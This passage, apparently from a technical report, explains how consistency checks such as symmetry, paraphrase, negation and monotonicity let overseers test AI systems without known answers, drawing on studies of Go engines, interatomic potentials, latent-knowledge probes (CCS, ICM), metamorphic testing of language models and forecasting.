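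This experiment also shows that the choice of summary can hide failures. The average difference under rotation left out refusals and claims of a forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 had the largest average because it gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs. DeepSeek Chat's average was much lower but covered only 32 pairs, and it had the smallest share of consistent pairs of the six models.

On the other four tests, which included mirroring and swapping colours, more consistent models were generally also more accurate, as measured against Stockfish. The consistency and accuracy rankings differed only in the order of the top two models. This is some evidence that an overseer can use consistency to choose between systems, but it comes from six models. One of the four consistency measures also used Stockfish's evaluations, which makes the agreement less surprising.

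### Stones that change nothing in Go

Overseers can also use transformations that preserve the answer for reasons other than geometry. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones to Go positions in places where the stones could not affect the outcome, such as territory one player already controlled. A good player should then choose an equally good move and expect the same result.

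The rules of Go don't guarantee that a given stone is meaningless, so the team used a strong engine, KataGo with 800 simulations (steps of search) per position, as an examiner. They treated two boards as equivalent if the examiner's estimated chance of winning changed by no more than 0.1. This makes the invariant soft, and the examiner has to be reliable on both boards.

They applied the test to KataGo with only 50 simulations, using 19 games that the engine AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. In 11 games (58%), they found a position where the added stones moved KataGo's estimate at least 0.5 away from the examiner's. In 13 games (68%), they found one where KataGo chose a move that reduced its chance of winning by at least 0.5. Without search, KataGo's network failed in both ways in every game.

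These percentages measure how easily someone looking for errors can find one, rather than how often KataGo makes them. A game counted as a failure if the search found a single bad position among the roughly 600,000 altered positions available for that game, so the percentages are not comparable with Leela's.

Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them, and agreed on the other 10 only after more thought and discussion. When they also saw the move that the engine had chosen on the original board, they recognised all the bad moves made without search, but only 70% of those made with it. More search thus makes errors rarer and harder for a weaker overseer to confirm.

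No stronger examiner is available when the system under test is already the strongest. Lan and colleagues suggest a partial solution. They gave the examiner its best move from the original board as a hint, which can let an engine find its own errors on the altered board.

They also noticed that the network relied too much on which move came last. The order of earlier moves rarely matters in Go, so they averaged the network's move preferences over two orderings of the same stones. The share of games in which one added stone caused a bad move fell from 84% to 58%, and with two added stones it fell from 100% to 89%. This is the same idea as averaging over an orbit, but with two versions of a position instead of eight.

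### How much a symmetry saves a learner

An engineer who knows a symmetry can build it into a model, which then needs fewer labelled examples. One correct evaluation of a pawnless board also gives the evaluation of every board the symmetry maps it to. The engineer still has to get that first evaluation from another source.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, worked out the saving for a standard method of fitting smooth functions to noisy data. After n examples, the error is proportional to

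(σ²V / n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, V is the size of the space of orbits, s measures how smooth the function is, and d is the number of dimensions of the space of orbits. A group of |G| transformations makes this space |G| times smaller than the original one, so n examples are worth n × |G|. With eight symmetries, 1,000 labelled examples do the work of 8,000.

The error itself falls by less than a factor of eight, because the exponent is below 1. If s equals d, the exponent is 2/3 and the error falls by a factor of four. In the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) adds that with limited data the gain can be smaller than the size of the group, and approaches it only as the data grow.

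Some groups are infinite, such as the rotations of a globe about its axis. A quantity that stays the same under these rotations depends only on latitude, so the learner has one dimension to handle instead of two. Reducing the dimension d changes the exponent, so the benefit grows with the amount of data.

The size of the group can be misleading, though. Elesedy and Zaidi studied linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Take a model with ten inputs and compare three symmetries:

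- If the answer stays the same however the inputs are reordered, all ten weights must be equal. The group has 3,628,800 transformations, and the learner has one number to find.
- If the answer stays the same when the inputs move round in a circle, all ten weights must again be equal, although this group has only ten transformations.
- If the answer stays the same when the first input changes sign, the first weight must be zero. The group has two transformations, and the learner has nine numbers to find.

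They proved that, for normally distributed inputs, imposing the symmetry reduces the expected squared error by σ²k/(n − m − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, m is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples (more than m + 1), and k is how many fewer numbers the learner has to find. With ten inputs, 31 examples and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error without any symmetry is 0.5. Either of the first two symmetries reduces this by 0.45, and the third reduces it by 0.05. A linear model with ten weights has little to gain from millions of transformations, while the more flexible functions that Tahmasebi and Jegelka studied can benefit from all of them.

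### When the model has the symmetry built in

If a model is designed to always obey a symmetry, for instance by averaging its outputs over all the equivalent versions of a question (the orbit), its wrong answers pass the symmetry check as reliably as its right ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 1, so the check has no power to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It can only reveal errors in the implementation of the design.

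A machine-learning interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, so that chemists can run simulations without slow quantum calculations. If the whole arrangement is rotated, the energy must stay the same and the forces must rotate with it. Some models have this symmetry built in, and others have to learn it from data.

*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tested 64 such models with fourteen checks that need no reference answers. Some checks concern symmetries, and others concern properties such as energy conservation. Most models with rotational symmetry built in scored above 0.98 out of 1 on rotation, while the PET, ORB and AllScaip models, which have to learn the symmetry, scored close to 0.

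A deviation δ from exact symmetry scores exp(−δ/0.001), so a deviation of 0.01 scores only 0.00005. All 64 models have small reported errors on ordinary test data, including those that scored close to 0. One of those, PET-OAM-XL, scored above 0.9 on eight of the other thirteen checks. A low score proves that a model lacks exact symmetry, but its predictions may still be good overall.

A model with one symmetry built in can still be tested for others. Many designs guarantee rotational symmetry but not reflection symmetry. DPA-4-Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on rotation and 0.04 on a reflection test. The reflection test uses the exception described above, where a symmetry fixes part of the answer. Hänseroth and Dreßler chose a crystal whose mirror symmetry forces one component of the internal stress to be zero, while a rotation forces two others to be zero. If a model gets only the first component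 wrong, it fails on reflections rather than rotations.

Engineers usually teach a model a symmetry by adding transformed copies of the training examples. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) estimates how much work this takes for each symmetry by counting the copies needed. Inversion, which reflects every atom through a central point, takes one extra copy of each example. Reordering identical atoms takes far too many, since 20 identical atoms have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

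Rotations lie between these extremes. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that the remaining asymmetry shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of randomly rotated copies, so making it ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many. Hänseroth and Dreßler describe using rotated copies as a remedy that takes little computation, but at that rate this is true only if approximate symmetry is good enough.

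*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes another way to teach a symmetry, in which training also pushes a general-purpose network's internal representations to change in step with rotations. The network performed about as well as leading models with the symmetry built in, and 40% to 60% better than a model trained on rotated copies. Such a model can still break the symmetry, so failing the symmetry test is still informative, but passing is weaker evidence, as with any invariant a system was trained to satisfy.

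## Paraphrase and negation: the same question in other words, and its opposite

Ordinary language has symmetries too. Rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves the correct answer alone, and negating a statement reverses whether it is true, much as swapping White and Black reverses the sign of a chess evaluation. The two invariants are:

- Paraphrase: if x₁ and x₂ ask the same thing, their correct answers are the same, so y₁ = y₂.
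- Negation: if statement x₂ is true exactly when statement x₁ is false, exactly one of y₁ and y₂ is "true". For probability forecasts, this means that the two chances add to one.

An overseer can use paraphrase and negation on nearly any question people can put into words. Someone who knows no biochemistry can still reword a question about an enzyme, or ask whether the opposite is true.

But neither invariant depends on the subject, so neither favours one answer over another. Suppose a system answers n yes/no questions, which it can do in 2ⁿ ways. If the overseer also asks the negation of every question, there are 4ⁿ possible combinations of answers. The negation rule leaves 2ⁿ of these, one for each way of answering the original questions. With ten questions, it cuts 1,048,576 combinations to 1,024 but rules out no set of answers to the original ten. Requiring paraphrases to get the same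 answer has the same effect.

These checks therefore catch errors only if the errors depend on the wording. A system that guesses at random passes a negation check half the time, so a pass gives one bit of evidence against guessing. A system with a consistent misconception, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains, always passes because it gives the same wrong answer in every wording and rejects the negation.

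### Looking for truth inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied negation to a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, instead of to its answers. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat a common misconception even if its hidden states distinguish true statements from false ones. The researchers reasoned that few features of the hidden states besides truth would take opposite values for a statement and its negation, so searching for a feature that does might find truth without any labels.

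Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts are a contrast pair.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the hidden states.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. This removes the difference that comes only from the last word.
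4. Train a probe, here a simple linear classifier, to turn each hidden state into a probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add to one, so on its own it allows the degenerate solution of 0.5 for every text. The second term, for confidence, is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero, so on its own it allows 0 for every text. The two terms sum to 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5), 1 for (0, 0), and 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1). The sum is zero only if one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

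The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's answers means "true", because a probe that satisfies it perfectly still does so if every answer is reversed. Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy on the test set, and suggested that statements joined by "and" could identify the correct direction without labels. If A is true and B is false, "A and B" is false. Reversing all three answers would make A false and "A and B" true, which is impossible.

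They tested six models on ten datasets with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would give 50%. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

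Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result may not show that knowledge remains in the model when a prompt is misleading, because they noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models. The extra text may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual rather than because it was false.

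Another of their results suggests that the loss contributed little. They took the difference between the two hidden states in each pair, found the direction in which these differences varied most, and classified the questions by that direction alone. This method, a form of principal component analysis (PCA), uses neither term of the loss but still reached 70.1% accuracy.

### Any feature can satisfy negation

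Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't identify truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now let a probe have p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score, even though its answers are just h. This is the same result as the earlier count of 2ⁿ possibilities.

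The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing both p⁺ and p⁻ with one minus their values on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions without changing its loss, provided the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The original formula needed a small correction to meet this condition. So for any probe and any possible set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss.

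The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent all these rules, or that training would find them. In practice the result depends on which features are most prominent in the hidden states. So the team added other features and checked what the probes learned, training each method from 50 random starting points. Most results below are for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

They first added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes were supposed to learn whether a review was positive, but their accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

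A more realistic version added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. It is unclear whether the probes had found a representation of her belief because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

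The third experiment avoided such cues in the wording. The prompt gave examples in which Alice classified texts by topic, always answering wrongly when the topic was a company because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, although they did well on other topics. PCA stayed accurate in this experiment.

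The prompt mattered even without an added feature. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the methods did better when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally. An overseer without labels has no principled way to choose between such prompts.

These experiments show that respecting negation doesn't explain why CCS worked. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in every experiment, so the results don't show that the hidden states lack information about truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes truth is the most prominent difference left between the two texts after normalisation removes the largest one, the wording of the answer.

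Adding more rules of logic would leave fewer features that satisfy them all, but researchers disagree about how many would remain. Collin Burns argued that only a few truth-like features would, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and a consistent set of beliefs obeys the rules of logic whether or not it is true. They offered this as a conjecture, and their experiments used only negation.

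### What label-free elicitation has found since

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), Wen and colleagues' algorithm from the first section, also searches for labels without an answer key. Besides checking for contradictions, it favours labels the model can infer from one another. The table compares ICM with CCS and with training on human labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on provided labels |
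|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last column are correct benchmark answers for the first two tasks and single human judgments for Alpaca. The comparison favours CCS because its figures use the network layer and direction that gave the highest accuracy.

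Wen and colleagues give a small example of how the two parts of ICM work together. Take four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false. Requiring exactly one claim in each opposing pair to be true leaves four, but this logical constraint can't distinguish the right labelling from its exact opposite. The model associates honesty with writing correct code, so labels that treat them alike are easier to infer from one another, which leaves two labellings. To choose between these, the algorithm relies on the model's understanding of "harmless", which makes the claims for honesty and correct code more likely to be labelled true.

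Wen and colleagues then removed the logical-consistency term. Results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended in the degenerate solution of giving every claim the same label. Across tasks, removing the term often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged but made the results more variable. They conclude that mutual predictability is mainly responsible for the method's success, and that the logical rules mostly serve to prevent such degenerate solutions.

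*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this works. It treats coherence as a preference for behaviour that is likely as a whole under the pretrained model, or equivalently, behaviour with a short description under that model. The method needs no labels for the new task, but the paper describes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. On this account, most of the information comes from what the model learned in pretraining, and the invariant helps extract it. If the model learned a misconception thoroughly enough, the most coherent labelling could include it.

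Coherent labels are also easier to learn from. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compared ICM labels with less coherent labels whose accuracy was within half a percentage point of theirs. Models given the ICM labels as examples did better on all four datasets, by about eight points on two sets of opinion-survey questions. When asked separately about two mutually exclusive options, they also contradicted themselves less often than models given correct labels. Coherence can thus improve what a model learns even when its examples are no more accurate, so an overseer can't rely on the consistency of the model's answers instead of measuring their accuracy.

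The benchmarks may make label-free methods look more reliable than they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on datasets with features more prominent than truth, with unequal numbers of true and false examples, or with questions to which the model could not give a well-defined answer. No method tested performed reliably well on any of these challenges. Combining several methods, or adding training on easier labelled questions, only partly helped. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the related point that CCS still needs someone to assemble data with clear positive and negative cases.

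### Testing language models by rewording

An overseer can test only a model's answers, without using its hidden states. The largest study of this kind is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the source of the roughly 560,000 tests mentioned in the first section. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text.

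On average, 18% of tests ended in a violation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The differences between relations were much larger:

| Change to the input | Expected effect on the answer | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Change capitalisation | None | 10% |
| Switch between active and passive voice | None | 15% |
| Translate into another language and back | None | 16% |
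| Paraphrase | None | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | None | 19% |
| Replace words with antonyms | Different answer | 27% |
| Add a negation | Different answer | 27% |
| Swap the two things in a one-way relation | Opposite relation | 80% |

The last row concerns relations such as "parent of". If Ann is Ben's parent, swapping their places should turn the answer into "child of". Cho and colleagues list this swap among the relations that produced many violations and few false alarms. The negation test is weaker than the exact rule at the start of this section, because it requires only a different answer, not the opposite one.

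Some violations come from randomness in the model. The team reran about 99,000 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. But repetition didn't separate real faults from false alarms. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time. When the rewording itself was at fault, 46% failed every time, presumably because the model kept responding correctly to a question whose meaning had changed.

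### When the rewording changes the meaning

The paraphrase rule holds without exception only if the two questions are equivalent, and the negation rule only if the two statements are opposites. Both conditions are difficult to guarantee in natural language.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the paraphrase rule with "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent", which should both count as positive. The example works if the only possible answers are positive, neutral and negative. If the system rates sentiment on a numerical scale, "excellent" should score higher than "good", and a test that requires equal scores would flag correct answers as errors. Whether a rewording is valid therefore depends on the question as well as the sentence.

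Two statements are not negations of each other if both can be false. For example, "Women will hold over half the US Senate in 2035" and "Women will hold under half the US Senate in 2035" would both be false if women held exactly 50 of the 100 seats. The exact negation of "over half" is "half or fewer".

About 38% of the violations that Cho and colleagues checked by hand were the false alarms mentioned in the first section, and bad rewordings were their most common cause. A program meant to add a harmless misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Other false alarms came from comparing free-text answers with a similarity score, which often failed to match different ways of saying that the answer was unknown. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no false alarms of this sort, because it has only three possible answers.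 *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, reduce the influence of bad rewordings by multiplying the violation rate by a score for how similar the original and altered texts are. For example, a violation rate of 0.33 with a similarity of 0.87 gives 0.29. Texts garbled almost beyond recognition might have a violation rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11, which gives 0.07. This helps a tester choose which relations to use, but it can't establish that two particular questions are equivalent, because sentences that differ only by the word "not" are similar in wording but opposite in meaning.

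Changes that can't affect the meaning are safer. The *LLMORPH* paper gives GPT-4o a passage that describes a cirque as the area in which a glacier forms, then asks which features glaciers form, with instructions to use only the passage. The model answered "unknown" to the original and "cirque" after the program added extra spaces. "Unknown" was correct because the passage doesn't say that glaciers carve cirques, although they do. An overseer who knew none of this could still tell that one of the answers was wrong.

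### Whether agreement predicts accuracy

Cho and colleagues used datasets with known answers, so their figures also show how often right and wrong answers passed. Over all the tests, about 83% of correct original answers passed and 73% of incorrect ones did. The likelihood ratio is 1.13, so a pass provides about 0.2 bits of evidence. Most of that small difference disappears within each task:

| Task | Correct answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed |
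|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 88% | 88% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 82% | 79% |
| Sentiment | 73% | 72% |
| Relation between two things | 69% | 66% |

These percentages come from rounded figures, so differences of a few points are uncertain. They combine all the relations tested, not just paraphrases, and a correct original answer fails if the model gets the altered question wrong. For the last task, the team also picked one acceptable relation at random as the label, so some answers counted as wrong were right. Still, in these tests an overseer could learn almost nothing from a pass about whether the original answer was correct.

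Other research has found agreement more useful. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and grouped those with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. For ten answers, it is zero if they all mean the same thing and log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if they form five groups of two. High semantic entropy predicted errors on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and mathematics.

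By contrast, Harsh Raj and colleagues (2023) found little or no correlation between consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Semantic entropy detects answers that a model makes up, which tend to vary between samples. The 2024 paper excludes errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data, and TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to provoke such errors.

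Agreement between samples is also stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. Suppose a model always repeats an answer it knows, but otherwise picks at random among ten names. A wrong name then recurs in a second sample a tenth of the time, so agreement provides 3.3 bits of evidence that the answer is right. With two possible answers, a wrong guess recurs half the time, and agreement provides one bit. If the model has learned the wrong name, it repeats that name every time, and agreement provides no evidence.

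ICM nevertheless reached 91% on TruthfulQA. It measures how well each claim's label fits the labels of many unrelated claims, not just those of its rewordings. A misconception can be labeled true in every rewording and still fit poorly with a set of labels that is otherwise correct. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that Llama, the model they used, had seen the benchmark during pretraining, so the 91% may overstate how well the method would work on questions that nobody has answered.

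## Monotonicity: knowing which way an answer must move

Symmetry, paraphrase and negation fix exactly how two answers relate, but often a person knows only which of the two should be larger. Nobody knows how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2036, but the total can't be lower than the total for 2032. An answer is monotonic if it can only move one way as the question changes, and an overseer can check the direction without knowing the correct values.

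To apply this, the overseer needs a way to rank questions. Write a ≥ b if question a is at least as large as question b in every respect the overseer has listed. The invariant is

a ≥ b ⟹ yₐ ≥ y_b,

where yₐ and y_b are the correct answers. If the answer should fall as the question grows, the last inequality points the other way.

The ranking is usually a partial order, so some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose a judge compares criminal records by the number of adult convictions and the number of juvenile charges. A record with three convictions and one charge is worse than one with two convictions and no charges. But if one record has three convictions and no charges, and another has one conviction and two charges, neither is worse on both measures and the invariant doesn't apply. Such pairs become more common as measures are added. If the measures vary independently and never tie, the overseer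 can rank half of all random pairs with two measures, but only one in eight with four. Testers therefore usually take one question and make altered copies that are clearly larger or smaller.

The direction is often obvious in problems that are hard to solve:

- Adding a road to a map can't lengthen the shortest route between two towns, because the old route is still there.
- Adding a restriction to an optimisation problem can't improve the best achievable value, because every plan that satisfies the new rules also satisfied the old ones.
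- The men's 100 m world record can't get slower over time.

As with symmetries, at least one answer must be wrong by half the discrepancy or more. If a forecaster predicts a 100 m record of 9.50 seconds for 2032 and 9.56 for 2036, at least one forecast is off by 0.03 seconds or more.

### What the right order is worth

Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 orders, only one of which is fully correct. A forecaster who guesses at random therefore passes once in 120 tries, and a pass gives 6.9 bits of evidence against random guessing. With ten numbers, a pass gives 21.8 bits.

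A forecaster who believes that the number of Everest climbers will double every year is badly wrong but always passes the monotonicity check, however many years the overseer asks about. Passing gives no evidence against a wrong trend in the right direction, or against a forecaster who gives the same number for every year, which is a degenerate solution that the invariant allows.

Many real errors lie between these extremes, where the trend is roughly right but noisy. Suppose each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation equals the true difference between two neighbouring years. The two forecasts will then be in the wrong order 24% of the time. If the overseer doubles the true difference by picking years twice as far apart, this falls to 8%, so closely spaced questions are a harder test.

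### Two experiments from 2023

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 50 questions about quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records and the total number of people who have achieved some feat. Each model made forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The team ran every question several times and used the median.

They scored each set of five forecasts by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the forecasts are in the expected order and −1 if they are in the opposite order. They counted a violation as strong if (1 − ρ)/2 was above 0.2, which means ρ was below 0.6. This threshold is lenient. If two neighbouring forecasts are swapped, at least one must be wrong, but ρ is still 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, 21 avoid a strong violation, so passing gives only 2.5 bits of evidence against random guessing.

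GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 42.0% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.0%, compared with 82.5% for random orders. The models' rates were lower, at 26.0% and 12.0%, with a setting that made their answers more random and medians of six runs instead of three.

Fluri and colleagues argued that uncertainty doesn't excuse these failures, because a model's uncertainty should also move in the right direction. For example, a forecaster who expects the 100 m record to be between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025 is inconsistent if they expect it to be between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030. The record can't rise above its 2025 value, so the upper limit shouldn't rise either.

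In their other experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. For each suspect, they made five copies with a worse criminal record and five with a better one, changing one or two features such as the charge or the number of prior crimes. They found inconsistent decisions in 78 cases (5%). A worse record turned a refusal into an approval in only three of these, and a better record turned an approval into a refusal in seven. The other 68 involved an answer of "undecided".

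A judge who decided by tossing a coin would fail on about 97% of suspects, because each suspect has five chances to produce a contradiction. GPT-3.5-turbo did far better, probably because the records contained so few features that it could apply simple rules. But a judge who refused bail to everyone would have had no violations.

### What newer models do

Later tests use different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked language models for probabilities as they strengthened the evidence over four steps. In English, five models' estimates moved the wrong way 27.8% to 33.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 50% if the estimates never tied. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (29.2% and 29.3%). The same models broke the rule for nested events, such as winning the World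 Cup and surviving the group stage, at most 10% of the time.

Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training corrects failures on one-step rules more easily than failures to update consistently over several steps. The invariant is also less certain here than for world records, because a person has to judge that each new piece of evidence strengthens the case.

Models do much better when the instructions make the direction explicit. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four language models that label behaviour as safe or unsafe according to written rules. Loosening the rules should only change verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe". Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of those changes went in the expected direction. A two-way verdict hides small errors, since a judge's estimate of the danger can move the wrong way without changing the verdict. Asking for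 a probability from 0 to 100 exposes these movements.

### Upper and lower bounds

A monotonicity check compares two unknown numbers. If the overseer can find one of them, that number bounds the other, which is much more informative than the comparison alone.

Suppose a bakery makes bread and cakes. A tray of bread uses 2 kg of flour and one hour of oven time, and earns $4. A tray of cakes uses 1 kg and one hour, and earns $3. The bakery has 10 kg of flour and 7 hours of oven time, and an AI system claims that the highest possible profit is $24. If x is the number of trays of bread and y the number of trays of cakes, the problem is to maximise

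4x + 3y, subject to 2x + y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 7.

Any plan within the limits (a feasible solution) gives a lower bound on the best profit. Five trays of bread earn $20, so the best profit is at least $20. For an upper bound, the overseer can drop a restriction, which can't lower the best profit. Without the oven limit, the bakery would turn all its flour into cakes and earn $30. Without the flour limit, it would fill the oven with bread and earn $28. The best profit is therefore between $20 and $28, and the system's claim is possible but unproven.

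The system can prove its claim by supplying a plan and two weights. The plan is three trays of bread and four of cakes, which uses exactly 10 kg and 7 hours and earns $24. The weights are 1 for flour and 2 for oven time. The overseer multiplies each limit by its weight and adds the results:

1 × (2x + y) + 2 × (x + y) ≤ 1 × 10 + 2 × 7,

which simplifies to 4x + 3y ≤ 24. The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than $24. Since one plan earns exactly that, the claim is correct.

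Finding the weights that give the lowest upper bound is an optimisation problem called the dual. The overseer doesn't need to solve it or trust whoever did, because any non-negative weights give a valid bound as long as the weighted sum counts each tray at its profit or more. This bound would rule out an incorrect claim of $26, which the earlier bounds would allow.

For linear problems like this one, if a best value exists, some set of weights gives a bound equal to it. This can fail when the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose someone wants to attend as many of four meetings as possible, but every pair of meetings clashes, so the correct answer is one. Each clash limits that pair to one meeting, and adding the limits for two pairs that cover all four meetings gives an upper bound of two. No weights can lower this bound, because attending half of each meeting would satisfy every limit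 and add up to two. The overseer needs a different argument to rule out two.

An upper bound limits how far a plan can fall short of the best one, even if the plan doesn't reach the bound. A monotonicity check alone can't do this. If the overseer has a plan that earns $20 and knows that no plan can earn more than $28, the plan is at most $8 short of the best.

### Models that have to obey the direction

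Lenders often want a model's estimate of default risk to rise with a borrower's debts, so that they can explain its decisions. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measured how much accuracy models lose under this constraint. It tested gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on five credit datasets. The software can enforce a direction by rejecting branches that would move the prediction the wrong way and limiting the values at the ends of the remaining branches.

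His main measure was AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The constraints reduced it by roughly 0 to 2.9%. A 2.9% reduction would take an AUC of 0.800 to 0.777. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and highest on smaller ones with many constrained features.

Neural networks are harder to constrain. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) explains that designs which guarantee monotonicity restrict what a network can learn, while training penalties don't guarantee that its later answers will be monotonic. The paper's method uses automated theorem provers to guarantee monotonicity for an ordinary network. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) reports higher accuracy than earlier monotonic methods, and *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) slightly improved on its accuracy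 for COMPAS, the dataset from which Fluri and colleagues took their bail cases. The newer network was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.8%, and had 37 parameters instead of 23,112. A network can therefore satisfy the invariant everywhere and still be wrong about three cases in ten. Because both networks are monotonic, comparing them doesn't measure how the constraint affects accuracy.

The direction is also known for only some features. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) lists a known direction for 4 of the 13 features in COMPAS and 8 of the 280 in a dataset about blog posts.

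An engineer can also correct forecasts that are in the wrong order. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 70% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 65% always reduces their total squared distance from the true probabilities, by at least 0.005. But if the true chances are 60% and 40%, the change makes the first forecast worse, because it was already exactly right.

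Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways to correct forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. They required the probabilities to be in the right order, and those of opposite or mutually exclusive outcomes to add up correctly. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, by only 2.8%. Prompting a language model to make the forecasts consistent worsened the score by 4.0%.

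Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning. This reduced order violations by 83% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. But the training also rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes, and the Brier score improved by only 2.7% without the reasoning. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have depended on the reasoning rather than on consistency alone.

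### When something else changes too

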